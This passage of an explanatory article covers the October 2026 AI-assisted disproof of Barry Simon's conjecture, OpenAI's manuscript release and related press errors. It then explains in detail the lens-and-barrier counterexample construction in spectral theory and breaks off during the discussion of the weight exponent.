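# ChatGPT and Simon's conjecture, Tao's use of Claude on an OpenAI manuscript, and the dispute that followed (October 2026)

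## What happened in October 2026

In October 2026, a proof about a 26-year-old conjecture in quantum mechanics made news, and the mathematician Terence Tao revised a draft of a different paper with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The proof is in *Lenses Make Many Points* (2026), which the mathematicians Simon Becker and Mengxuan Yang developed with ChatGPT, OpenAI's publicly available AI system. In 2000 the mathematical physicist Barry Simon had conjectured, roughly, that if a quantum particle's surroundings push on it weakly enough, some of its waves can always travel off to infinity. Becker and Yang showed that this is wrong. The draft Tao revised was a number theory paper written by an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI posted it on 6 October with about 700 others.

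On 26 October the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr covered both events in one article, together with a membership drive by mathematicians who refuse to work for AI companies. All three were real, but presenting them together wrongly suggests one connected story, in which ChatGPT proved an old conjecture, Tao tidied up the proof with a rival company's model, and thousands of mathematicians protested in response.

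### Conjectures, preprints and checked proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have some reason to believe but have neither proved nor disproved. Proving it means deducing it step by step from definitions and established theorems. Simon's conjecture has a common form, "every object of this kind has that property". A proof has to cover every such object, whereas a single counterexample, an object without the property, disproves the claim. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler disproved the conjecture by finding that the next one, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417.

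Anyone can check Euler's counterexample by multiplying, but Becker and Yang's takes a whole paper to establish. Theirs is a potential, a function that says how strongly the surroundings push on the particle at each point of space. They had to prove that it is weak in the sense Simon required and that the travelling waves he expected are still missing. Headlines that mention a proof are therefore accurate to that extent, but the paper proves that the conjecture "is false".

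Their paper is a preprint, meaning that they made it public without waiting for a journal to have it refereed. Mathematicians have long shared work this way because refereeing is slow, and they can correct or withdraw a preprint at any time. OpenAI's manuscripts are also preprints. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

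Much of the confusion in the press comes from the use of "OpenAI" for both ChatGPT, which Becker and Yang used, and the model that wrote the manuscripts. ChatGPT is a public service that runs on models OpenAI has released, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, in the week of Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The manuscripts came from a different model, which the public could not use in October. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of 21 September, OpenAI began training this model on 28 August, and it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by the date of the notice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement that accompanied the manuscripts on 6 October, OpenAI called it an "internal frontier model" and said that the company was still working towards a responsible release.

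In that announcement, OpenAI said that an average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking". Pro is a version of ChatGPT for heavy use. OpenAI was using it only as a measure of computing power, and ChatGPT did not write the manuscripts.

For many of the manuscripts, OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which an argument is written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as typed, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions express the intended theorem. The check does not cover the prose, so a proof can pass in Lean while the accompanying paper is nearly unreadable and omits the earlier work it builds on. Some manuscripts did not come with a Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on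 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's caution in the introductory file to its collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results whose proofs nobody had yet put into Lean.

OpenAI published all this in a repository on GitHub, a website that programmers use to store and share code. A repository is a folder of files with a history of every change to them. Anyone can copy a public repository and edit the copy. To get the edits into the original, the editor sends a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the owners can read line by line, discuss, and accept or reject. Programmers have worked this way for years, but it is still unusual for the text of a mathematical paper, because authors normally answer letters about a paper and correct it themselves.

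### The order of events

On 12 September, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding on the website Proofs and Prompts. The association (AHM) asks its members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. Its founders had not yet seen any manuscripts from OpenAI's October collection. They complained about the conduct of AI companies in general and addressed, among others, editors whose journals were "overrun with AI-generated submissions". GPT-6 Astra was new that week, and OpenAI was already advertising its results on decades-old problems.

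OpenAI published its release on 6 October, 24 days after AHM's announcement. According to Retraction Watch, it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Three were withdrawn the next day, leaving 719.

Tao used Claude to revise a manuscript from the OpenAI release. He teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal in 2006, and keeps a widely read blog, *What's new*. The manuscript is about Siegel zeros, also called Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory and are unrelated to quantum particles. On 19 October the blog carried a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros do not exist, and on 20 October it carried an experimental challenge on arguments for ruling them out.

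Becker and Yang's preprint appeared around 23 October. On 24 October Tao's blog carried a short notice about oai-math-revised, a new repository where volunteers were to rewrite the manuscripts of the OpenAI release. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explained in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's write-ups "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They invited students, professors and enthusiasts to take part, and asked for reviewers to check revisions in particular subjects. The 36Kr article came out two days later.

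By then, several items about AI and mathematics had appeared within a week, and most of them mentioned OpenAI. People probably connected them for those reasons alone.

### Correcting the 36Kr article

Becker and Yang disproved Simon's conjecture with a counterexample, with help from ChatGPT. In their paper's AI disclosure, they credit ChatGPT with a great deal, including steps that surprised them. They also report that they thoroughly rewrote the argument and the manuscript before publishing, and they declare in the paper that they take full responsibility for its mathematical content. They mention neither Claude nor Tao in the disclosure.

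The notice about oai-math-revised on Terence Tao's blog is a guest post by Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward. The line under its title ends "by Terence Tao", but a note directly below, signed "T.", identifies it as theirs. The post is filed under "advertising" and is a few sentences long. It does not mention Claude, Simon's conjecture or any revision that Tao had made himself. It is good evidence that a community effort to revise OpenAI's papers had begun, but it provides no evidence about what Tao did with Claude.

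The 36Kr article refers to the Association for Human Mathematics, the name on the organisation's own website, as an "Alliance" of mathematicians, possibly because of a translation error. The French site Developpez.com also got the name wrong. Its article *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* called it an association of "human mathematicians", but "human" in the name describes the mathematics. The founders describe mathematics as a human endeavour and want to keep it one.

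The Association for Human Mathematics' size is easier to determine because its membership is public. Its *Members* page showed 808 names in early October. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reported 1,008 on 21 October, five days before the 36Kr article. So "thousands" was too high by at least a factor of two.

Fewer members still have given up AI in their own research. That promise is optional, and those who make it belong to what the association calls its AI-free caucus, which had 532 members in early October and 654 on 21 October. The other 354 people on the 21 October list had promised not to work for the companies or to publish machine-written text, but they had not promised to stop asking chatbots for help in finding proofs. According to the headline on Developpez.com, however, more than a thousand mathematicians had pledged to keep AI out of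 their research.

The Developpez.com report presents the revolt as a consequence of OpenAI's mass publication. The dates show that AHM did not begin that way, though the publication may have helped it grow. Two hundred people joined between the early October count and 21 October. Some may well have signed because of the 722 manuscripts, and others may have signed because of newspaper coverage of the association or a colleague's request. The totals don't show how many people had each motive. The association already had its name, its commitments and most of its members before Becker and Yang's preprint became public, by which time the list had passed a thousand.

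The 36Kr article gave the number of OpenAI's manuscripts as 719, while most reports give 722. Both figures are correct, because OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October and 719 remained after the withdrawals on 7 October.

The OpenAI release also has one connection to the disproof of Simon's conjecture. The conjecture was on a list of open problems about quantum mechanics that Simon published in 2000. Becker and Yang explain in their disclosure that they came back to it when it "remained among the few of Simon's problems left untouched by OpenAI". They also knew that mathematicians had proved very little in its favour, even under stronger assumptions than Simon's, and they began to suspect that it might be false.

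## What Simon's conjecture said and why it was believed

In quantum mechanics, a wave function ψ describes a particle, and |ψ(x)|² gives the probability density of finding the particle at the point x. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the integral of |ψ|² over all of space must be finite. Mathematicians call such a function square-integrable. The Schrödinger operator H acts on these functions by the rule

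Hψ = −Δψ + Vψ.

The Laplacian Δ sums the second derivatives of ψ in each coordinate direction, and −Δ accounts for the particle's energy of motion. The potential V adds the energy from the particle's surroundings at each point. H also determines how the wave changes with time. After time t, ψ becomes e^(−itH)ψ.

The spectrum of H is the set of energies that the operator allows. Simon's conjecture concerns the type of spectrum, because two operators can allow the same energies while one lets particles escape and the other traps them all. The definition of the types starts with the spectral measure of a single wave ψ, which gives the probability that the measured energy of a particle in that state falls within any given range.

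### Three kinds of spectrum

A free particle, with V = 0, has absolutely continuous spectrum. For every vector k, the plane wave e^(ik·x) satisfies Hψ = |k|²ψ, so the spectrum contains every energy from zero upwards. A plane wave is equally large everywhere, so it is not square-integrable. An actual particle is a packet of many plane waves, and its spectral measure has an ordinary density spread over a range of energies. As the packet travels outwards, the probability of finding the particle in any fixed region tends to zero. *The absolutely continuous spectrum of finitely differentiable quasi-periodic Schrödinger operators* (2021), a paper on a model of electrons in ordered materials, identifies the absolutely continuous spectrum with the energies at which the system "exhibits transport", as in an electrical conductor.

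A particle between two impenetrable walls has pure point spectrum. If the walls are a distance L apart on a line, the wave must vanish at both, so the only possible waves are sin(nπx/L), with energies (nπ/L)² for n = 1, 2, 3, .... Each of these energies is an eigenvalue, meaning that Hψ = Eψ has a square-integrable solution, and a particle in such a state stays where it is. A well of finite depth has a mixed spectrum, with eigenvalues below zero for trapped particles and absolutely continuous spectrum above zero for particles with enough energy to escape.

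The eigenvalues in these examples are separate from one another, but an operator's eigenvalues can also be packed so densely that every interval of positive energies contains some. Its spectrum is then the whole half-line [0, ∞), the same as a free particle's, even though every wave is a combination of localised states.

In a singular continuous spectrum, no single energy has positive probability, yet the spectral measure sits entirely on a set of energies whose total length is zero. (One such set is the Cantor set, which remains after one removes the middle third of an interval, then the middle thirds of the remaining pieces, and so on forever.) Averaged over long times, a particle with such a spectrum leaves any bounded region, but it may keep coming back. In their survey *Spectral Properties of Schrödinger Operators with Decaying Potentials*, Denisov and Kiselev describe an example that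 goes back to David Pearson. The potential consists of bumps of the same shape along a half-line, with heights a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrink to zero and gaps that grow faster than any geometric progression. If the sum of the squares a_n² is finite, as it is for heights of 1/n, the positive spectrum is purely absolutely continuous and waves get through. If the sum is infinite, as it is for heights of 1/√n, the positive spectrum is purely singular continuous and waves do not get through.

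### The condition and the conclusion

Simon considered real potentials V on d-dimensional space, with d at least 2, that satisfy

∫ |x|^(1−d) |V(x)|² dx < ∞.

The weight |x|^(1−d) looks odd until one writes the integral in polar coordinates. A sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r^(d−1), which cancels the weight exactly, and the condition becomes

∫₀^∞ ( ∫ |V(rω)|² dω ) dr < ∞,

where ω runs over all directions. One adds up V² over the directions at each distance r, and then integrates the result over r as if the problem were one-dimensional.

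For V(x) = (1+|x|)^(−β), which is the same in every direction, the integral is the surface area of the unit sphere times ∫₀^∞ (1+r)^(−2β) dr. The second factor equals 1/(2β−1) when β is greater than 1/2 and is infinite otherwise. In the plane, the integral is 2π for β = 1 and 10π for β = 0.6, and it diverges logarithmically at β = 1/2. The dimension affects only the area of the sphere, so the threshold is 1/2 in every dimension.

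This potential falls steadily to zero, and such potentials preserve absolutely continuous spectrum for every positive β. Simon's *Twelve Tales in Mathematical Physics* (2020) credits the underlying one-dimensional theorem, on potentials of bounded variation, to Weidmann. The exponent β measures the potential's size, and the hard question is whether some irregular potential of the same size can stop the waves.

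Simon's condition also allows potentials that do not shrink at all in some places. For example, a ridge of height 1 could run outwards across the plane forever, with width r^(−0.1) at distance r. Seen from the origin, it takes up an angle of about r^(−1.1). The ridge meets the condition because the integral of r^(−1.1) from 1 to infinity is finite (it equals 10). Denisov and Kiselev noted that V may even grow along some directions, but they thought the conjecture plausible because V still decays on average.

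The conjecture's conclusion is that −Δ + V has absolutely continuous spectrum of infinite multiplicity at almost every positive energy. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total length is zero. Multiplicity is the number of independent waves that share an energy. A free particle on a line has two, one travelling left and one travelling right. In two or more dimensions it has infinitely many, because a wave can vary with direction in infinitely many independent ways. Simon therefore conjectured that a weak potential still leaves infinitely many independent travelling waves at almost every positive energy.

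His conjecture allowed for other waves as well. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner found an oscillating potential of size about 8/x that has an eigenvalue, and so a trapped wave, at energy 1, among the energies of the travelling waves. Sergei Naboko and Simon later built potentials, decaying only slightly more slowly than 1/x, whose eigenvalues are dense among the positive energies. Those potentials are square-integrable on the half-line, and travelling waves still exist at almost every positive energy, so creating trapped waves is not enough to disprove the conjecture.

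### Thresholds on the line

The first general theorems assumed that |V(x)| is at most C(1+|x|)^(−β) for some constant C and some β greater than 1. Tosio Kato and Shige Toshi Kuroda published theirs in 1959, and Shmuel Agmon published his in 1975. These results hold in every dimension. Physically, the condition on β means that a fast particle moving away from the origin is practically free beyond some point. Its distance from the origin is roughly proportional to the time elapsed, so the total effect of V along its path is comparable to the integral of r^(−β), which is finite only for β above 1.

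Until the 1990s, mathematicians knew almost nothing about β between 1/2 and 1 unless V was also smooth or had some special form. They did know, from work by Kotani and Ushiroya, that random potentials decaying no faster than x^(−1/2) can destroy the absolutely continuous spectrum altogether. In *Tosio Kato's Work on Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics*, Simon (2017) recalls that he realised in the mid-1990s that the range between 1/2 and 1 was a natural problem and pointed his graduate students to it. He also raised it at the 1994 International Congress on Mathematical Physics in Paris.

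Alexander Kiselev, one of those students, proved in 1996 that absolutely continuous spectrum persists on the line for β above 3/4. Two years later Michael Christ and Kiselev, and separately Christian Remling, lowered the threshold to 1/2. They could not lower it further, because Remling had already constructed potentials with β below 1/2 and no absolutely continuous spectrum.

One can see where 1/2 comes from with a change of variables that Denisov and Kiselev explain in their survey. Let u solve −u″ + Vu = k²u on the line, and write u = R sin θ and u′ = kR cos θ, so that R is the wave's amplitude and θ its phase. A short calculation gives

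(log R²)′ = (1/k) V(x) sin 2θ.

If V is zero, the amplitude never changes. If V is small, θ still grows at a rate close to k, so sin 2θ keeps changing sign and most of the contributions cancel. But V also shifts the phase slightly, which adds a term of order V² to the equation. For random potentials and for Pearson's widely spaced bumps, these second-order terms add up to a total comparable to the integral of V². The amplitude stays bounded and the wave travels if that integral is finite. Otherwise the amplitude grows without limit, and in the random case with β below 1/2 the result is pure point spectrum.

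This suggested that the right condition on the line was ∫V² < ∞, with no assumption about the pointwise decay of V. In 1999, Percy Deift and Rowan Killip, then Simon's student, proved that for every square-integrable V on the line, the absolutely continuous spectrum of −d²/dx² + V is [0, ∞) with multiplicity 2.

Their proof does not follow individual waves. It starts from an identity that specialists in scattering had long known. Suppose V vanishes outside some bounded interval. A wave of energy k² that arrives from one side is partly reflected, and a fraction T(k) of it gets through. If E₁, E₂, … are the negative eigenvalues, then

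½ ∫ log(1/T(k)) k² dk + (2π/3) Σ |E_j|^(3/2) = (π/8) ∫ V(x)² dx,

where the first integral runs over all real k. Neither term on the left can be negative. The integral of V² therefore limits how much the potential can reflect. To let through only a millionth of the wave at every k between 1 and 2, for instance, V needs ∫V² to be at least 82, whatever its shape. Each further factor of a million adds another 82 to this minimum, and complete blocking over that range would need an infinite integral.

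For a general square-integrable V, Deift and Killip cut the potential off at larger and larger distances, applied the identity each time and passed to the limit. This gave a lower bound on the integral of log μ′ over any bounded interval of positive energies, where μ′ is the density of the spectral measure. If μ′ were zero on a set of positive length in the interval, that integral would be minus infinity, so μ′ is positive at almost every positive energy.

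### Why the same rule seemed likely in higher dimensions

When the potential is radial, meaning that it depends only on the distance r from the origin, the higher-dimensional problem reduces to many one-dimensional ones, because each wave splits into components with fixed angular patterns. In three dimensions, the component with angular momentum ℓ behaves like a wave on a half-line with potential V(r) + ℓ(ℓ+1)/r². For radial V, Simon's weighted condition becomes ∫V(r)² dr < ∞. The Deift–Killip theorem then gives absolutely continuous spectrum for every ℓ, and since there are infinitely many values of ℓ, the multiplicity is infinite. Simon wrote that the theorem implies the radial case of his conjecture and is essentially equivalent to it.

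Radial potentials also showed that Simon's condition could not be weakened much. Rotating a one-dimensional potential of size r^(−1/2) with purely singular spectrum about the origin gives a potential in d dimensions that has no absolutely continuous spectrum and only just fails the condition.

The general case also has a one-dimensional form. In polar coordinates, −Δ + V becomes an operator on a half-line whose potential at each radius r is an infinite matrix, with V mixing the angular patterns. *Schrödinger operators with matrix potentials* extends the Deift–Killip result to matrices of any finite size, so mixing finitely many patterns does not break the result. But Denisov and Kiselev pointed out that the infinite matrix has an unbounded angular part and that the matrices at different radii do not commute.

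Two related problems gave further reason to believe the conjecture. One concerns the Dirac operator, which describes relativistic electrons. Denisov proved the conjecture's exact counterpart for this operator in three dimensions. He showed that, for a certain type of interaction with V bounded and satisfying Simon's weighted condition, the absolutely continuous spectrum is the entire real line.

The other problem replaces space with a tree in which each point has two descendants. There are about 2^n points at distance n from the root, so a factor of 2^(−n) replaces |x|^(1−d). Denisov's *Multidimensional L2 conjecture* (2012) reports that a bounded potential V preserves all of the free operator's absolutely continuous spectrum if the weighted sum of V² is finite. It is even enough that the sum of V² along a random path has a positive probability of being finite. Denisov took this as a hint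 that Simon's condition might be stricter than necessary. The tree turned out to be misleading because it has no loops, so a wave in one branch can reach another only by going back through the point where they divided. The counterexample depends on waves bending sideways from one direction into another, which they can do in a plane.

A classical theorem of von Neumann and Kuroda gave a general reason for caution. It shows that an arbitrarily small perturbation, measured in a kind of square-sum norm, can turn the spectrum of any self-adjoint operator, such as H, into pure point spectrum. The Deift–Killip theorem shows that potentials on the line cannot do this to a free particle. But Denisov and Kiselev remarked that its proof had "a certain air of magic about it", since it rested on an exact identity, and that nobody had found a general principle behind it. Without such a principle, the one-dimensional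 theorem was weak evidence about potentials in the plane that vary with direction.

### What mathematicians had proved in higher dimensions

For Schrödinger operators with non-radial potentials, every theorem needed an extra assumption. Galina Perelman proved that absolutely continuous spectrum fills the positive half-line if

|V(x)| + |∇_θ V(x)| ≤ C(1+|x|)^(−1/2−ε)

for some positive ε, where ∇_θ V measures how V changes with direction. The decay rate is the one that Simon's conjecture would suggest, but the potential has to become nearly radial far from the origin.

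Safronov (2011), in *Absolutely continuous spectrum of a typical Schrödinger operator*, relaxed this. He let W(r, θ) be the integral of V along the straight ray from the origin in direction θ up to distance r, and he assumed that

∫ |x|^(1−d) |∇W(x)|² dx < ∞.

The radial part of ∇W is V itself, so this condition includes Simon's. The rest of the condition limits how much W can differ between neighbouring rays. This restriction matters because a wave bends when one side of it passes through more potential than the other, which is how a glass lens focuses light. Safronov's conclusion is also weaker than Simon's, because it covers the operators −Δ + αV only for almost every real α. A particular strength of the potential, such as α = 1, could be an exception.

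Other results relied on cancellation. Denisov allowed potentials of the form V = div Q in three dimensions, where the vector field Q and its divergence both decay faster than |x|^(−1/2). Such a potential oscillates, and its positive and negative parts largely offset each other. Another theorem by Safronov covers potentials in dimension d ≥ 3 with decay exponents above d/(d+1), or 3/4 in three dimensions. It too needs a further condition on the low frequencies of V that forces the potential either to decay quickly or to oscillate.

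One of Denisov's theorems let V vary freely with direction, but it applied only when V was confined to thin, extremely widely spaced spherical shells in three dimensions. If |V| is less than v_n everywhere on the nth shell, and the sum of the v_n² is finite, the absolutely continuous spectrum survives. This condition depends on the largest value of |V| on each shell, whereas Simon's uses an average over directions. A potential with a tall barrier on a tiny part of each shell could therefore satisfy Simon's condition but violate Denisov's.

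None of these theorems covered the central case. Denisov wrote in 2012 that "nothing is known" about potentials that decay slightly more slowly than 1/|x| when nothing else is assumed about them. He doubted that the existing methods could settle the full conjecture, and Safronov called the problem very hard. Neither suggested that the conjecture was false. But the theorems are at least as consistent with a false conjecture as with a true one that is hard to prove, because their extra assumptions either prevented the potential from focusing waves or kept it too weak to reflect them strongly.

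### Problem 8 and Simon's later review

In *Schrodinger Operators in the Twenty-First Century* (2000), Simon listed 15 open problems for a book connected with that year's mathematical physics congress in London. The conjecture is Problem 8, and in the wording given by MathWorld's *Simon's Problems*, the task was to "prove" that the operator has absolutely continuous spectrum of infinite multiplicity. Problem 7, by contrast, was the question of whether any potentials on a half-line that decay faster than x^(−1/2) have some singular continuous spectrum. Denisov largely answered it and Kiselev completed the answer, which is yes. Artur Avila and his collaborators solved other problems on the list, including the "ten martini problem", about an operator whose spectrum is a Cantor set.

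Problem 8 was still open in 2017, when Simon ended his long review of Kato's work with two conjectures. The other was a conjecture that Konrad Jörgens had made in 1971, and Simon mentioned that some researchers had come to suspect it was false. He recorded no such suspicion about his own. He said that several people had worked hard on it without success, sometimes publishing weaker results they had found on the way. (Simon had also made a different conjecture in 1983, about potentials with a strong singularity at the origin, which Perelmuter (2026), in *Separation for Schrödinger Operators. A Counterexample to Simon's Conjecture*, disproved in September 2026 for every dimension from five upwards.)

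In the same review, Simon wrote that it would be interesting to prove an easier version of the conjecture, only for potentials bounded by C(1+|x|)^(−β), for any one fixed β between 1/2 and 1. Becker and Yang's theorem does not settle this version. Their potential is bounded and satisfies the integral condition, but the theorem gives no pointwise rate of decay.

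## How the counterexample traps waves cheaply

In the plane, the potential that Becker and Yang developed with ChatGPT consists of infinitely many rings around the origin, with wide empty regions between them. Each ring reflects almost all of the wave that reaches it. Together, the rings must also meet Simon's condition, which in polar coordinates requires ∫₀^∞ ∫₀^(2π) V(r, θ)² dθ dr to be finite. The problem is to make infinitely many rings reflect this well while keeping the integral finite.

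### Why complete rings cost too much

The simplest reflector is a circular wall of height h and thickness w centred on the origin. A wave with energy E below h shrinks by a factor of about e^(−w√(h−E)) as it crosses the wall, so very little of it comes out on the far side. The wall adds 2πh²w to the integral that Simon's conjecture requires to be finite, whatever the wall's radius. For example, a wall of height 3 and thickness 2 adds about 113 at radius 10 or 10 billion.

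No finite number of walls can trap the wave, because a little of it tunnels through the last wall and, with nothing beyond to stop it, travels off to infinity. But each wall contributes 113, so the total for infinitely many walls is infinite.

Lowering the walls with distance does not help. If the squares of their heights have an infinite sum, the integral that Simon's conjecture requires to be finite is infinite too. If the sum is finite, the waves escape, at least from the thin, widely spaced shells that Denisov studied in *Wave propagation through sparse potential barriers*.

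A wall with gaps uses less potential, in proportion to the share of the circle it covers, but the wave normally goes through the gaps. In Denisov's setting, the shells are so far apart that the wave hits each one "almost like an outgoing spherical wave". If such a wave spreads evenly over all directions, a wall that covers 1% of them stops only about 1% of the wave.

Becker and Yang put a weak potential, the lens, in front of each wall to steer the wave into many narrow channels. The wall, which they call the barrier, then has to cover only the ends of the channels.

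### The lens

Each ring starts from a number b, the radius of a disk that contains all the earlier rings. The other parameters depend on b and on an exponent σ, which is 0 for Simon's condition. A positive σ gives a stricter condition by adding a factor |x|^σ to the integral.

| Symbol | Meaning | Formula | Value for b = 100, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | final strength of the lens | b² | 10,000 |
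| R | inner radius of the ring | A^(3/2) | 1,000,000 |
| ℓ | small exponent that gives the estimates some slack | (1 − 3σ)/16 | 1/16 |
| η | exponent for the extra width of the barrier segments | 2ℓ | 1/8 |
| M | number of channels | A^((3/2+ℓ)/2) | 1,334 |
| d | thickness of the barrier | A^ℓ | 1.78 |

Becker and Yang round A and M up to whole numbers. The lens extends from r = R to r = 2R. The barrier lies just beyond 2R, and the whole ring ends before 9R/4.

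Around each circle the lens has M identical valleys, one per channel. Near the valley at θ = 0, its height is

V_lens = (2aM²/r²) · (1 − sech²(√a · Mθ)).

The function sech x = 2/(e^x + e^(−x)) equals 1 at x = 0 and falls quickly towards 0 on both sides. The lens therefore vanishes along the middle of each valley and rises to a plateau of height 2aM²/r² between valleys. The strength of the lens, a, grows from 0 at r = R to A at r = 2R, and the valleys narrow as a grows.

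For motion across a single valley of this shape, the lowest-energy state is exactly sech(√a · Mθ). Its sideways energy is aM²/r², half the height of the plateau. When a is large, every other state has energy close to the plateau's height or above it, so a wide gap separates the lowest state from the rest. If the valley changes slowly compared with the size of this gap, a wave that starts in the lowest state stays in it and narrows along with the valley. Physicists call such a change adiabatic.

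The wave also has to start in the lowest state. At r = R the lens has no strength, so the lowest state is constant across the channel. A wave of moderate energy that comes from inside the disk of radius b can oscillate only about b times around the circle. There are many more than b channels, so the wave is nearly constant across each one.

The change is slow enough for a wave of energy E only if the ratio R√E/M² is small. M must therefore be larger than √R, and Becker and Yang make it only slightly larger. For σ = 0 it is R^(25/48), or about R^0.52. Denisov had drawn attention to this range in his 2012 survey. He expected angular patterns with more than about √r oscillations at distance r to become increasingly prominent, and thought this might be why nobody could make the existing methods work for general slowly decaying potentials.

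The lens strengthens mostly near its outer edge. Apart from some smoothing, a grows roughly like 1/(2 − r/R), so it is about 10 at r = 1.9R and about 100 at r = 1.99R. It reaches A only in a final stretch of length comparable to R/A. The gap above the lowest state grows in proportion to a, so the lens can change faster towards the end without disturbing the wave. The late rise also keeps the lens weak enough overall to satisfy the conjecture's hypothesis.

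### The barrier

A segment of barrier, at most 3 high, stands at the outer end of each channel. It completely covers the angles with |Mθ| ≤ A^(−1/2+η) and tapers to zero at twice that distance from the centre. The wave arrives with a width of about A^(−1/2) in the same variable, so the segment is about A^η times as wide as the wave. The part of the wave that misses the segment is at most of order e^(−cA^η) for some positive constant c.

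A plain wall of height 3 can stop waves with energies below 3, but the counterexample has to stop waves of every positive energy. For the higher energies, Becker and Yang use layers that alternate between heights 0 and 1, each a quarter of a wavelength thick. The small reflections from successive layers reinforce one another, as in the layered coating of a laser mirror. At energy E, each pair of layers multiplies the wave's amplitude by √(1 − 1/E). For E = 4 this factor is 0.87, so 16 pairs, with a total thickness of 27, reduce the amplitude tenfold.

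One such stack works only for energies close to the one it was designed for. Finitely many stacks, placed one behind another, cover all energies up to a chosen ceiling. Becker and Yang raise the ceiling from ring to ring, slowly enough that the stacks always fit within the growing thickness d. A ring's estimates also do not apply to energies below R^(−1/4). This lower limit falls to zero as the rings go out, so every positive energy is eventually in range.

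The stacks are the reason for choosing η = 2ℓ. A wave may have to cross several stacks meant for other energies before it reaches its own, and in the worst case it grows on the way by a factor of e^(Cd), where C is a constant and d = A^ℓ. With η = 2ℓ, the missed part of the wave remains negligible even after this growth, because e^(−cA^(2ℓ)) shrinks much faster than e^(CA^ℓ) grows.

Raising the energy ceiling does not raise the cost, because the height stays at or below 3 and the total thickness is still d.

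### The cost of one ring

Take the lens first, with σ = 0. Its height is at most 2aM²/r², so V² is at most 4a²M⁴/r⁴. Integration over all directions gives a factor of 2π. With r = Rt, and since r is at least R,

cost of lens ≤ 8π (M⁴/R³) ∫₁² a² dt.

Because a behaves like 1/(2 − t) until it reaches A, the remaining integral is at most a constant times A. The cost is therefore at most a constant times

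M⁴A/R³ = A^(3+2ℓ) · A · A^(−9/2) = A^(2ℓ−1/2) = A^(−3/8).

If the lens had its full strength all the way from R to 2R, the integral of a² would be A² instead. The estimate would then be A^(5/8), which grows from ring to ring. (The lens actually continues at full strength through the thickness of the barrier, but this adds only a small fraction to its cost.)

For the barrier, V² is at most 9 and the thickness is d. Each segment spans an angle of at most 4A^(−1/2+η)/M. There are M segments, so M cancels and the barrier covers a total angle of at most 4A^(−1/2+η), however many channels there are. Hence

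cost of barrier ≤ 9 · d · 4A^(−1/2+η) = 36A^(ℓ+η−1/2) = 36A^(−5/16).

The extra weight for positive σ multiplies both estimates by about R^σ, which is A^(3σ/2). The exponents of A become

- lens: 2ℓ + 1 − (3/2)(1 − σ) = −6ℓ,
- barrier: (3/2)σ + ℓ + η − 1/2 = −5ℓ.

Both are negative when ℓ is positive. For large A the barrier contributes more, and the whole ring contributes at most a constant times A^(−5ℓ).

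### The first two rings in numbers

For b = 100 and σ = 0, the lens begins at a distance of one million and is one million units long. A wave of energy 1 has a wavelength of 2π, so the lens is about 160,000 wavelengths long. The lens can be very weak because it acts on the wave over such a long distance. Its plateau is less than 0.01 high even at the outer edge, and it barely slows the wave.

At r = 2R, neighbouring channels are about 9,400 units apart, and about three-quarters of the wave in each channel lies within 15 units of the centre line. The full-height part of each barrier segment, called the plateau, extends 47 units to each side of that line and misses about 0.4% of the wave. Together, the plateaus cover about 1% of the circle.

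Ignoring constants, the cost is of order A^(−3/8) ≈ 0.03 for the lens and A^(−5/16) ≈ 0.06 for the barrier. The barrier's constant of 36 raises its bound to about 2. A complete ring of the same height and thickness would have a cost of about 100.

The next ring starts from b = 3R, or three million, which puts A at 9 × 10¹² and the new R at 2.7 × 10¹⁹. It has about 13 billion channels, and the barrier plateaus cover roughly 0.0004% of the circle. Again ignoring constants, the barrier contributes about 10⁻⁴ to the sum, and the third ring's barrier contributes about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Each contribution is about half the cube of the one before, so the sum converges extremely fast and the first ring accounts for nearly all of it.

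These numbers illustrate only the scaling, because the theorem needs b to be large and b = 100 is far too small. The barrier in the example is 1.78 units thick, too thin to hold even one of the smooth transitions between its stacks, which are each two units long. The lens needs a still larger b. At energy 1, the bound on the wave's departure from the lowest state is a constant times A^(−1/16) log A. Without the constant, this is about 5 for b = 100 and falls below 1 only when b is around 4 × 10¹⁴.

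Starting further out makes the integral in Simon's conjecture as small as one likes, with no drawback for the proof. Becker and Yang also add a small, rapidly decaying potential, which they need to prove that the spectrum is pure point. Its contribution to the integral can be made arbitrarily small too.

Every barrier reaches height 3 somewhere, so the heights do not shrink in the same way. To make the whole potential low, Becker and Yang replace V(x) with cV(√c · x) for a small number c. With c = 0.01, the potential becomes a hundred times lower, its features become ten times wider, and its cost falls by a factor of 1,000. Every energy is also multiplied by 0.01, but the new potential still stops waves of all positive energies because the original did. A small enough c therefore gives a potential that is nowhere higher than a millionth, has a cost below a millionth, and still leaves no travelling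 waves.

### How much extra weight is affordable

The theorem covers every σ from 0 up to, but not including, 1/3. To see where 1/3 comes from, ignore the small exponents ℓ and η. M² is then about R, and with the extra weight the two costs are roughly

- lens: A · R^(σ−1),
- barrier: A^(−1/2) · R^σ.

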